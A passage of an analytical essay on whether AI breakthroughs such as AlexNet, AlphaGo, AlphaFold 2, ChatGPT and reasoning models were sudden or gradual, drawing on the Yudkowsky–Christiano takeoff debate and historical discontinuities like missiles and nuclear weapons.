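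Most of the other improvements behaved differently. The team took a modern Transformer and reversed four refinements that developers had made since 2017. When they measured the refinements one at a time and multiplied the gains, they predicted a saving of a factor of 3.55. When they reversed all four at once, they measured a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Testing the parts of AlexNet one at a time could mislead in the same way, because the Toronto team had adjusted them to work together.

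Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 2023 budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. Because such gains multiply, the team measured shares on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, 88 percent of the total comes from two changes, the move to the Transformer (352 times) and a better split of the training budget between model size and amount of text (3.7 times). For a developer with a very small budget, the gain from better methods may have been only about 20 times over the whole period, less than the 32 times the team gives for ten years of hardware progress.

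Much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions could thus be the growing benefit of a couple of them. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the baseline used for comparison. The team considered a series of ever-larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

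### How firm the evidence from language models is

The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the earlier study, calls the extrapolation heroic because it stretches the results across a 100,000-fold range. Ho still gives the argument considerable weight, but he thinks better data also explains much of the progress.

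Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their total is by making the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, while keeping the measured results at a small budget fixed. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The estimate has also changed between versions. The listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for a 2026 machine-learning conference gives 6,930, about twice the current figure. But in both versions, nearly 90 percent of the logarithmic gain depends on scale.

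The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but the team found very little published work on training large LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. Something similar happened with optimizers, the rules for adjusting a network's weights. Many researchers thought an older optimizer was far worse for Transformers until somebody found settings that nearly closed the gap.

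By contrast, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the paper may understate the effect of scale because it assumes that mixture of experts saves a factor of two at every budget. Two other studies found savings of 7 and 20 times, which grow with the budget.

The paper includes no experiments on data, but a newer study partly supplies them. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a model with each of the 49 combinations. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This doesn't contradict the importance of the Transformer, because every recipe they tested used one.

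They conclude that data and recipe hardly interact, since adding a separate effect for each explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding separate effects still explains 93 percent of the variation in the invented exam table above, where the combined gain was 50 points instead of 30. Multiplying their separate savings for data and recipe also gives a factor of 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. By that measure, data and recipe were partial substitutes.

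Their models were small too, and they warn that selecting text carefully may matter less for large ones. They add that better recipes probably helped most by making very large training runs possible, an effect that tests on small models can't detect.

### The cost of finding the right method

Substitution tests usually measure the computing power needed to train a finished system, but researchers also need computing power to find out what to train. The pseudonymous writer gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that this is why neural networks took so long. With the right techniques, people could have built impressive demonstrations years earlier on existing supercomputers. But they could not find those techniques without running many failed prototypes, and nobody would pay for supercomputer time to do that. Researchers found what worked only after computing became cheap enough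 for them to fail repeatedly on almost no money. If they had known the techniques from the start, gwern writes, they "would have simply seen a gradual increase in capabilities from the 1980s".

On hardware a hundred times slower, a patient team could still have managed AlexNet's final training run, but Krizhevsky's year of adjustments would have taken a century.

The knowledge researchers lacked may have been short enough to fit in a brief message once somebody had it. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* describes work by Arora and Zhang, who wrote out everything an expert in 2011 would have needed to be told to train an ImageNet model with 95 percent accuracy. It came to 1,032 bits, or about 129 typed characters. The essential new ideas were batch normalization, which keeps the signals between layers in a steady range, and connections that let signals skip layers.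 The length of the message doesn't show how many experiments people had to run before they could write it.

How long the search takes depends on whether the missing ideas work separately. Suppose a researcher in 1989 had 20 candidate improvements, five of them good, and each test took three days on one workstation. If every good idea helps by itself, she can test all 20 in two months. If the five help only in combination, testing all 15,504 possible sets of five would take 127 years. So gwern's argument is strongest where the parts of a method depend on each other to work well. Karpathy's rerun is slight evidence of this. His first change raised the number of misread digits from 82 to 87, and a researcher who kept only immediate improvements might have dropped it.

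However, a lack of computing power doesn't fully explain why nobody found the improvements sooner on small tasks like the one in this rerun. LeCun's group could have run about 120 three-day trainings a year on a single workstation, and shifting the images by a pixel was easy to try. gwern also claims that general methods such as neural networks look worst in their early years, when computers are weak and hand-built rivals do better. The Transformer doesn't follow this pattern, since it beat the LSTM even in the smallest comparisons that Gundlach and colleagues report. But the LSTM is also a neural network, so this isn't a direct test of the claim.

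### Possible and likely

Everyone who runs a substitution test today already knows which ideas succeeded. Karpathy chose dropout and a modern optimizer because they had become standard, and he had no reason to try the hundreds of failed ideas from the same decades. This hindsight makes the old inputs look closer to success than anyone could have known at the time. Later knowledge can also improve the old method. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTM without dropout, as developers of large language models now do, and it performed better than with the settings that a 2017 study recommended.

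A rerun can therefore refute a claim that a result was impossible without some input, but it can't show that people would have achieved it. Karpathy showed that 7,291 digits and a 1989 workstation were enough for a network that made 60 percent fewer mistakes than his copy of the original. To build it in 1989, someone would have had to think of dropout, believe in it enough to accept a training run four times as long, and combine it with several other changes. For the same reason, gwern's account of gradual progress from the 1980s is a fair description of what the machines might have allowed, but no experiment can test his further claim that there is no alternate history in which neural networks succeeded decades earlier.

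## Avoiding the opposite error of making every jump look gradual

Most of the checks so far have made AlexNet look less sudden. But a reader who digs up earlier networks, tries several scales and reruns old systems with later methods will nearly always find gradual progress behind a breakthrough, so finding it does not rule out a real jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* jokes that British economic output follows such a smooth exponential curve that one might ask, "What Industrial Revolution?"

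Retrospective smoothing means choosing a measure after an event because it makes the event look gradual. It is the reverse of compression, in which a historian presents many years of change as a single moment.

A commenter on Sempere's survey of 50 technologies complained that with enough archival work, hindsight and variables, somebody can show that anything was continuous, even the coronavirus pandemic, because the number of cases followed a smooth line. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether the effects were abrupt for large groups of people who had to make decisions, for example whether progress in large ships seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

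Sempere replied that he had not smoothed his cases. He had counted radar as a discontinuity because wartime funding made its development so fast, even though engineers built several versions, each a little less bad than the last. He added that if he had smoothed away some jumps, his figure of 24 percent would be a lower bound.

The Aztecs' surprise at European ships depended on what they knew as well as on what had happened. European ships had been growing for centuries, but the Aztecs had no way of following this. A full description of such an event should cover both how the technology progressed and who could see that progress.

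### Why a near miss may have no effect

Yudkowsky has argued about sudden progress since 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution to take decades, as the industrial one did. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended gradual progress in a 2018 essay, and he and Yudkowsky discussed the subject at length online in 2021. They disagreed about how suddenly AI will transform the world, but much of their argument was about how to interpret the history of other inventions.

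Yudkowsky says that after any fast change, someone will find earlier systems that "presaged" it and declare that it was not unprecedented. He accepts that such systems nearly always exist, but argues that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

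His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, a starting number N₀ becomes

N = N₀ × kⁿ

after n generations. Suppose we start with 100,000 neutrons and wait for 10,000 generations. If k is 0.999, about five neutrons are left, but if k is 1.001, there are about 2.2 billion. A historian who plots k will see a tiny improvement of 0.2 percent, and one who plots the number of neutrons will see an explosion. Both graphs are correct, but only the second would matter to someone standing nearby.

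Astral Codex Ten illustrates the same idea with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, the only result is a paper in a minor journal. When it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. When people later find the right measure, they see that the rate of progress was the same in both years.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that there will always be some measure, group or period for which a more or less straight line fits. A historian who searches for smoothness this way has the same problem as one who finds a convergence by trying many combinations of readiness dates.

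Yudkowsky's argument shows that a precursor can have most of the technology and little of the effect. We can't use it to estimate how often this happens, because he chose Bitcoin and the chain reaction to illustrate it. It is also unclear what 95 percent of a technology means, since little of AlexNet was new if we count every standard part, but all of it was new if we count only the parts that differed from the Swiss networks.

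Another of his examples, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, works less well. He is right that their earlier prototypes did not just fly slightly slower. But as Grace notes, early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, so the first flight had little immediate effect on how people travelled. According to AI Impacts, the first version of a new device or capability is "almost always terrible". Its researcher found this pattern in a sample that started mostly from suspected jumps, and he estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one of his proposed patterns is mostly wrong.

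### Why jumps should be rare where people are trying

Christiano mainly argues that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. If the impressive version is very valuable, the worse one should be valuable too, so somebody will usually pay for it. He therefore expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast transformation about one chance in three.

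Christiano also argues that people work hardest on the measures they value and find most of the easy improvements early, so large jumps should be most common where few people have been trying. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is the step from chimpanzees to humans, which brought language, mathematics and spaceships in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Christiano replies that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make technology, so a few simple changes could greatly improve that ability. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful.

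Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the chief executive opens one, sales rise from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would not have missed such an easy gain for years.

Some historical evidence supports this argument. Grace reports an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for trends that measured a product feature, and 0.7 per trend for the others. People often care less about a single feature than about how well the whole product works. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also concludes that jumps of more than about ten years seem rare on "natural and desirable metrics". That conclusion depends on who decides which measures are natural and desirable, and when.

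Christiano's explanation carries a similar danger, because after any jump somebody can say that too few people had been trying. Testing that claim requires counting the people or the money involved before the jump. Image recognition fits fairly well, since only four teams entered the ImageNet contest in 2011 and none of them used deep learning. Explosives fit badly, because armies had valued them for centuries and nuclear weapons still produced an enormous jump. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are close to an exception but points out that they required a huge effort by a country that was already outspending the others on weapons.

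He accepts that progress can change speed, because new methods usually start out worse than old ones, improve faster and eventually overtake them. Suppose an old method scores 50 points and gains one a year, while a new method scores 20 and gains six. After six years, both score 56. From then on the best score rises by six points a year instead of one, but it never jumps, and anyone who followed both methods could have predicted when the new one would catch up.

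### Steady progress and a sudden record

The two views fit together once we add a threshold. Suppose the new method cannot compete until it meets some other requirement, which takes ten years. By then the old method scores 60 and the new one 80, so the record leaps by 20 points, or 20 years of progress at the old rate, even though neither method has jumped. The longer the new method takes to meet the requirement, the larger the leap will be when it enters.

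The 1919 flight across the Atlantic roughly fits this pattern. It had to wait until aeroplanes had a range of about 1,600 miles. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. If we assume steady growth, the speed of aeroplanes doubled every eight years, so an aeroplane with enough range in 1911 would have been only about twice as fast as a ship.

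The Daily Mail had offered a large cash prize for flying across the Atlantic. It suspended the prize during the First World War, and several teams prepared to compete when peace returned. So the jump in the record for crossing the ocean should not have surprised anyone who followed aviation.

The intercontinental missile makes the point more precisely, because physics links a missile's range to its speed. A ballistic missile burns its fuel at the start and then flies like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the lowest launch speed v that will carry it a distance R is given by

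v² = g × R,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The missile leaves at 45 degrees, so its speed over the ground is v/√2, and therefore

crossing speed = √(g × R / 2).

For 1,600 miles (about 2,575 kilometres), this is 3,550 metres per second, or nearly 8,000 miles an hour. Grace gives about the same figure and notes that it is 70 percent of the speed early intercontinental missiles reached. In August 1957, the Soviet Union's R-7 became the first such missile to pass a test. The shortest time for a weapon to travel from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

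A missile that could only just cross the ocean would thus have broken the speed record by a huge margin. The formula also gives about 2,000 miles an hour for a rocket with a range of only 100 miles, several times the speed of the aircraft that then held the record. Someone following short-range rockets could have worked out the approximate size of the jump in advance, and the trend in range would have helped them predict when it would happen. Grace concludes that an observer of these trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. We can't tell from doing the calculation today whether anybody did.

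Four of the ten events behind AI Impacts' largest discontinuities involved the speed of crossing the Atlantic: the aeroplane, the missile and the first two telegraph cables. The year before the second cable succeeded, a ship laid more than a thousand miles of cable, but the cable broke and the crew lost the end at sea. This failed cable was the kind of precursor Yudkowsky describes, with most of the technology and no effect. Yet people had used telegraphs on land for years, so they knew what a complete cable could do.

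The telegraph also shows that people looking for jumps can choose a measure that makes a jump look bigger. AI Impacts measured how fast someone could send a 140-character message. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took more than a week. The cable was therefore much faster for short messages, but a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. In 1945 they reached about 4,500 times. The earlier rise was two doublings, and the 1945 jump was eleven more, which would have taken over 5,000 years at the old rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost of explosives, although Grace calls these cost estimates very uncertain.

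Yudkowsky had predicted that somebody could make nuclear weapons look ordinary by plotting destruction against total spending. Such a graph might interest an army choosing what to buy, but it would not have given anyone warning before 1945, because scientists had only recently understood that such a weapon was possible and governments kept the work secret. The cost figures are therefore not evidence that people could have predicted the bomb.

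### What each side predicted

A view that can explain any history after the fact needs a record of predictions. In the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky said that events kept surprising people who believed in gradual progress. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could only say this about people whose view had made a different prediction, and asked what Yudkowsky himself had predicted. He thought Yudkowsky's view had done badly for 2015 to 2020, as far as it made predictions at all, and he offered to bet on the years up to 2025.

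Yudkowsky answered that his more confident claims are about AI far beyond human level. He said that progress from 2015 to 2020 had been even less like Hanson's gradual picture than he expected, and he counted this as his own error. He deserves credit for admitting this, but he did so after the events and gave no number, so nobody can grade his original expectation.

They had the same trouble with Codex, an AI system for writing computer code that OpenAI had recently released. Yudkowsky expected several jumps in its abilities over the following years, along with outside imitators. Christiano expected such systems to become steadily more useful as developers enlarged and improved them. Without an agreed test, either of them could count a large improvement in a new version as support for his view. Christiano did name one real difference between them. He expected AI to move slowly through the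 range of human ability on many tasks, while Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that it would move through quickly. But Christiano was not sure they could turn this into a bet, because he did not understand Yudkowsky's view well enough.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both often argued by analogy. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis", in which each player answers one comparison with another. Yudkowsky preferred nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers as examples of sudden change, while Christiano preferred chess programs, computers and ships as examples of gradual change. But some of these examples also support the opposite view. The steamship Great Eastern was one of the ten largest jumps AI Impacts found, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane was no faster than the ocean liners of a few years later.

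Their exchange about Go was more productive. Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen a scale in hindsight to make progress seem predictable. Christiano could reply that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo had beaten a leading professional. Its makers therefore could not have chosen the scale to make AlphaGo look ordinary, though the date does not show that the scale was the best one.

### A rule for both sides

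People who see a jump and people who see gradual progress should both name the measure before looking at the data, show that the smooth trend was available and that people watched it at the time, and report performance separately from effect.

If it is too late to name the measure in advance, the next best choice is one that people in the field were already using to judge success. Top-5 error qualifies for AlexNet because the contest organisers had used it since 2010. The number of adjustable weights, which rose fairly gradually between LeCun's network and AlexNet, doesn't qualify because people weren't judging success by it. Anyone who calls AlexNet a jump must also keep to the chosen measure, rather than switch from its error rate to its fame when the error rate turns out to be only a few years ahead of the trend.

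For a trend to count as a warning, people must have been able to see it. Dated publications can show that the figures were available, and citations, prizes, investments or written forecasts can show that somebody was paying attention. It matters who was paying attention, because work that looks gradual inside a laboratory can reach everyone else as a single announcement. The Swiss results on small photographs, for example, were available before AlexNet's win, but most vision researchers paid little attention to such tests.

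A technology's performance and its effect can change in very different ways. Penicillin is famous for transforming medicine, yet Grace reports that, among patients who took it, it was apparently not much more effective against syphilis than the previous drug. It was far less unpleasant to take, so more people were likely to get treatment. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could plausibly have been in wide use. A historian who looked only at the drug's fame would expect a jump that does not appear in either the cure rate or the death rate.

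The dispute over cars and horses has a similar cause. Christiano points out that many poor cars came before good ones, so cars replaced horses gradually. One critic replied that cars barely affected the horse trade until they suddenly became good enough to take it over. Both could be right if Christiano is describing the performance of cars and the critic is describing their effect on the horse trade. They would disagree about the facts only if both had named the same measure, such as the number of working horses each year.

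AlexNet's performance was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, but within a year most entrants in the ImageNet contest were using convolutional networks. Earlier work on recognizing digits and traffic signs makes the performance less surprising, but the field still switched to these networks abruptly.

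## Applying the checks to later breakthroughs

People have told convergence stories about many AI successes since AlexNet. Four of the best known concern AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go professional in 2016; AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein shapes in 2020; the language model GPT-3 and the chatbot ChatGPT, released in 2020 and 2022; and the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. These famous successes can't show how often convergences succeed, but they can still be used to test the claims of necessity, joint arrival and suddenness.

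### AlphaGo

In the popular version of the story, computers played Go badly until the lab DeepMind combined deep neural networks, Google's computing power and a large collection of human games. In March 2016, its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one, supposedly a decade before experts expected it.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968. In 2006, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many continuations and spending most effort on the promising ones. In December 2014, two groups independently published convolutional networks that predicted the moves of strong human players. One, by Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver, chose the same move as the human 55 percent of the time and beat an older program in 97 percent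 of games without looking ahead. Sutskever had worked on AlexNet, and Huang and Silver went on to build AlphaGo.

Neural networks were also improving rival Go programs. The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee, Brundage reported in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that one or two people at Facebook had used them to raise their program by two to three amateur grades within months. AlphaGo added a second network, which estimated who was winning, and a way to combine both networks with tree search.

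It also used far more hardware. Programmers measure playing strength on the Elo scale, on which a player who is d points stronger can expect to win this share of games:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 230 rating points means winning about 79 percent of games. DeepMind's paper rated Crazy Stone at about 1,930 and AlphaGo with a single graphics chip at about 2,180. It gave about 3,140 to the version with 176 graphics chips that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Of the 1,210 points between Crazy Stone and the match version, 960, or nearly four-fifths, appeared when DeepMind ran AlphaGo on more hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that hardware differences affect the whole record. At one event in November 2014, the programs ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo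 used 1,202 processors in its match a year later.

Method and computing power were probably complements, since Crazy Stone had no neural networks for the extra chips to run. The share of AlphaGo's success credited to each therefore depends on which we count first, so we can't conclude that four fifths came from spending. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen, another rival, on a similar cluster, which would have shown how much the hardware was worth without DeepMind's method. He also points out that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, far more than on earlier Go programs.

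In his 2021 discussions with Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone of strength a year since 1980, with a stone worth about 230 Elo points. By his count, the AlphaGo of October 2015 was four to five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, so it was at most a year ahead of the trend. The early part of that trend is uncertain because few programs played rated games before they joined an online server.

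DeepMind's strongest program of 2017 was much further ahead. Christiano put it about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five years, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and exaggerated ratings, his best guess was about ten. The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo contained little new technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. His argument fits the 2017 program well, but it is doubtful for the version that beat Fan Hui.

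Predictions about Go varied more than the popular version of the story suggests. Coulom said that success might be ten years away, but Brundage found no careful survey of experts. He reports that Michael Bowling, who had largely solved a form of poker, said in 2015 that it would take at most five years. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in ratings and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early.

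DeepMind later refuted the claim that human games were necessary. Its 2017 program AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), a simpler design made this possible by using one network to learn what the original AlphaGo had learned with two. Human games may still have been the quickest way to a strong program in 2015. The inputs also arrived at different times. Tree search was about eight years older than the move-predicting networks, and online servers had been collecting games for even longer. The self-taught method soon generalized to chess and the Japanese game shogi, but these also have fixed rules and a clear winner.

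### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In November 2020, DeepMind announced that AlphaFold 2 could predict this shape from the order of the amino acids, and called this a solution to a 50-year-old challenge. In the convergence story, a large public database, a new kind of neural network and Google's chips had finally come together.

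The database is the Protein Data Bank, which scientists founded in 1971 with seven structures. By 2020 it held about 170,000, each of which could take months or years of laboratory work. Since 1994, biologists have run a contest called CASP every two years. Teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can adjust a method to fit known answers.

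Much of the method came from the study of evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives only when the other changes to match. The two positions therefore tend to change together across related proteins from different species, which gives a clue to the protein's shape. Biologists tried to use this clue in the 1990s, but indirect links misled them. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C also seem to change together, even if they don't touch. Between about 2009 and 2011, several groups found statistical methods that separate direct links from indirect ones. In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group improved the predictions with a deep convolutional network. The first AlphaFold won CASP in 2018 with a similar approach, and AlphaFold 2 replaced most of that design with one related to the Transformer.

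CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100. The organisers lay the predicted shape over the true one and count the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their proper place. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

For the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to copy from, the best teams scored about 40 out of 100 in 2016. The first AlphaFold had a median score of 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 had 87.0 in 2020. At the 2016–2018 rate of about 9.5 points a year, the last gain of 28.1 points would have taken about three years instead of two, so AlphaFold 2 was about one year ahead of that trend. A perfect score would have put it only 2.3 years ahead.

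But the 2016–2018 rate already includes DeepMind's first success. In the ten years before 2016, the best scores on hard proteins had barely risen. If we assume the earlier rate was one point a year, the first AlphaFold was 17 years ahead of that trend in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 was another 26 years ahead in 2020. The proteins also change from one contest to the next, so none of these figures is exact.

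Like DeepMind, a university team made fast progress in 2018. It came second with a score of 52.5, achieving about two thirds of that year's gain over 2016. By 2020, however, DeepMind had a large lead. AlphaFold 2's typical error in positioning protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method.

After the 2018 contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, one of the people following the scores most closely, wrote on his blog that the problem might count as solved in two more contests, or four years, if the new trend continued. By "solved" he meant an average score of about 85. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in two years, even on the hardest proteins, which was earlier than he had forecast but not far off.

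Later experiments help test whether the inputs were necessary. The OpenFold team, which built a public reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, trained it on only 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number. Early in training, it was nearly as accurate as a version trained on all the data. The Protein Data Bank had that many entries by about 2000, so enough structures may have been available about twenty years before the method. However, AlphaFold 2 also needs large collections of related protein sequences, which grew mostly later. DeepMind used modest computing power, training the system for a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's own chips.

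The method has worked less well on RNA, a related kind of molecule with far fewer known structures. When CASP added RNA in 2022, the leading groups in that category did not rely on deep learning. This supports the claim that a large store of known structures matters, but it also means that success with proteins was a poor guide to how well the method would work on RNA.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

People usually explain today's chatbots as the product of the Transformer, text from the web and large clusters of graphics chips. GPT-3 demonstrated the combination in 2020, and ChatGPT surprised the public with it after its release on 30 November 2022.

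OpenAI's GPT-2, a Transformer model from 2019, had 1.5 billion adjustable weights. Microsoft's Turing-NLG followed in February 2020 with 17 billion, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion. Model size had been growing slightly more than tenfold a year, so GPT-3 arrived about eight months ahead of that trend. But size is an input, and a company can get ahead of the trend just by spending more.

A better measure is the loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power. GPT-3 followed this pattern closely. Its paper gives the curve

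loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the computing power used in training, in units of a thousand trillion calculations a second for one day. Every tenfold increase in C lowers the loss by about 10 percent. GPT-3 used about 3,640 units, for which the curve gives a loss of 1.73. On this measure there was no jump, and the curve was public before the model.

Particular abilities improved much more abruptly than loss. According to the GPT-3 paper, a version with 13 billion weights added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the full model was almost always right. The full model's loss was only about a tenth lower. Someone who knew the curve for loss could have predicted that drop, but not the improvement in addition.

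In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also writes of later models that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He reports log-perplexity, a form of the loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely continuations, and GPT-4's to a choice among about 2.5.

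ChatGPT was mostly a new way to use existing technology. Christiano and others had published a method for training AI systems on human preferences in 2017. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in InstructGPT, which it announced in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI trained the model to produce the kind of answer these raters preferred. The raters preferred answers from a small InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the full GPT-3.

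The public took up ChatGPT suddenly. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Members of the ChatGPT team told MIT Technology Review that the response had surprised them, since much of the technology had been available to paying developers for months. The main change was a free web page where anyone could talk to the model.

Forecasts written at the time were too low for some abilities. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022. Their median forecast was 12.7 percent, and the actual best score was 50.3 percent. They came closer on a broad test of academic knowledge, where they predicted 57.1 percent and the actual best score was 67.5 percent. So some of the progress surprised informed people, even though the models' loss was following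 a known curve.

GPT-3 fits the claim of joint arrival fairly well. The Transformer and Nvidia's V100 graphics chip both date from 2017, although web text had been accumulating for much longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that an older network could match the Transformer if given many times the computing power, so whether the Transformer was necessary depends on how much computing power was available.

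The claim of generality is weaker if the result being explained is ChatGPT's popularity. Meta had a large Transformer, web text and plenty of chips, but its chatbot BlenderBot 3 made little impression when it came out in August 2022. That November, Meta withdrew the public demo of another model, Galactica, after three days.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. People often attribute these models to a new convergence of capable language models, problems with checkable answers, and enough computing power for reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

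Researchers had tried these parts together on a smaller scale. In 2021, an OpenAI team had a language model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and trained a second network to choose the best one. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own worked solutions. The model attempted each problem step by step, and the researchers retrained it on the solutions that ended in the right answer, then repeated the process. When the model failed, they gave it the answer and asked for steps that led there. On a test of common sense, the trained model did about as well as one 30 times its size.

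This was two and a half years before o1, so the basic method was old, but the base models may not have been good enough. OpenAI says that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was good at using written steps, and that this motivated the work on reasoning models. If GPT-4 was the earliest model good enough, the last input became available about 18 months before o1.

Some outsiders expected a model of this kind. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, and a source compared it to STaR. Investors were less well informed. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, as investors worried that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought.

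R1 also comes close to a substitution test, because DeepSeek built it from the same base model as its ordinary chatbot, V3. In an experimental version, DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and proper formatting, without first showing it any human solutions. Its score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. So human solutions were not necessary, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek later said R1's additional training cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model.

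### How far ahead the first reasoning models were

To measure the jump, we need a score that covers models from before and after o1. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is by using models that were tested on several of them, then gives every model a single score. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

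In Epoch AI's newest full table, with data from 1 September 2026, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-mini 136.6 in September 2024. The best score rose by 3.8 points in the first 1.27 years, or 3.0 a year. At that rate, the next 6.6 points would have taken 2.2 years. They took 0.23, so o1-mini was 2.0 years ahead of the earlier trend. An earlier edition of the table gave GPT-4 125.8, which reduces the lead to 1.8 years.

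As with AlexNet, much depends on the choice of trend. The best score hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4, then rose quickly in spring 2024.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-mini's lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newest table | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| The same models, earlier edition | 3.3 | 1.8 years |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 4 months |
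| Epoch's line through ten leading non-reasoning models | 6.4 | 8 months |

The last row describes history and could not have served as a forecast in September 2024, because the line includes models released up to February 2025.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. At the lower end, o1-mini would be only 0.7 years ahead. At the upper end, there would have been no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so we could not calculate a lead.

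Nobody could have followed this index in 2024, because its scale depends on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Globaia, a site that charts the data, notes that Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, so old scores can shift by a few points. The index is useful for describing what happened, but it can't show that people at the time had a trend to follow or ignored a warning.

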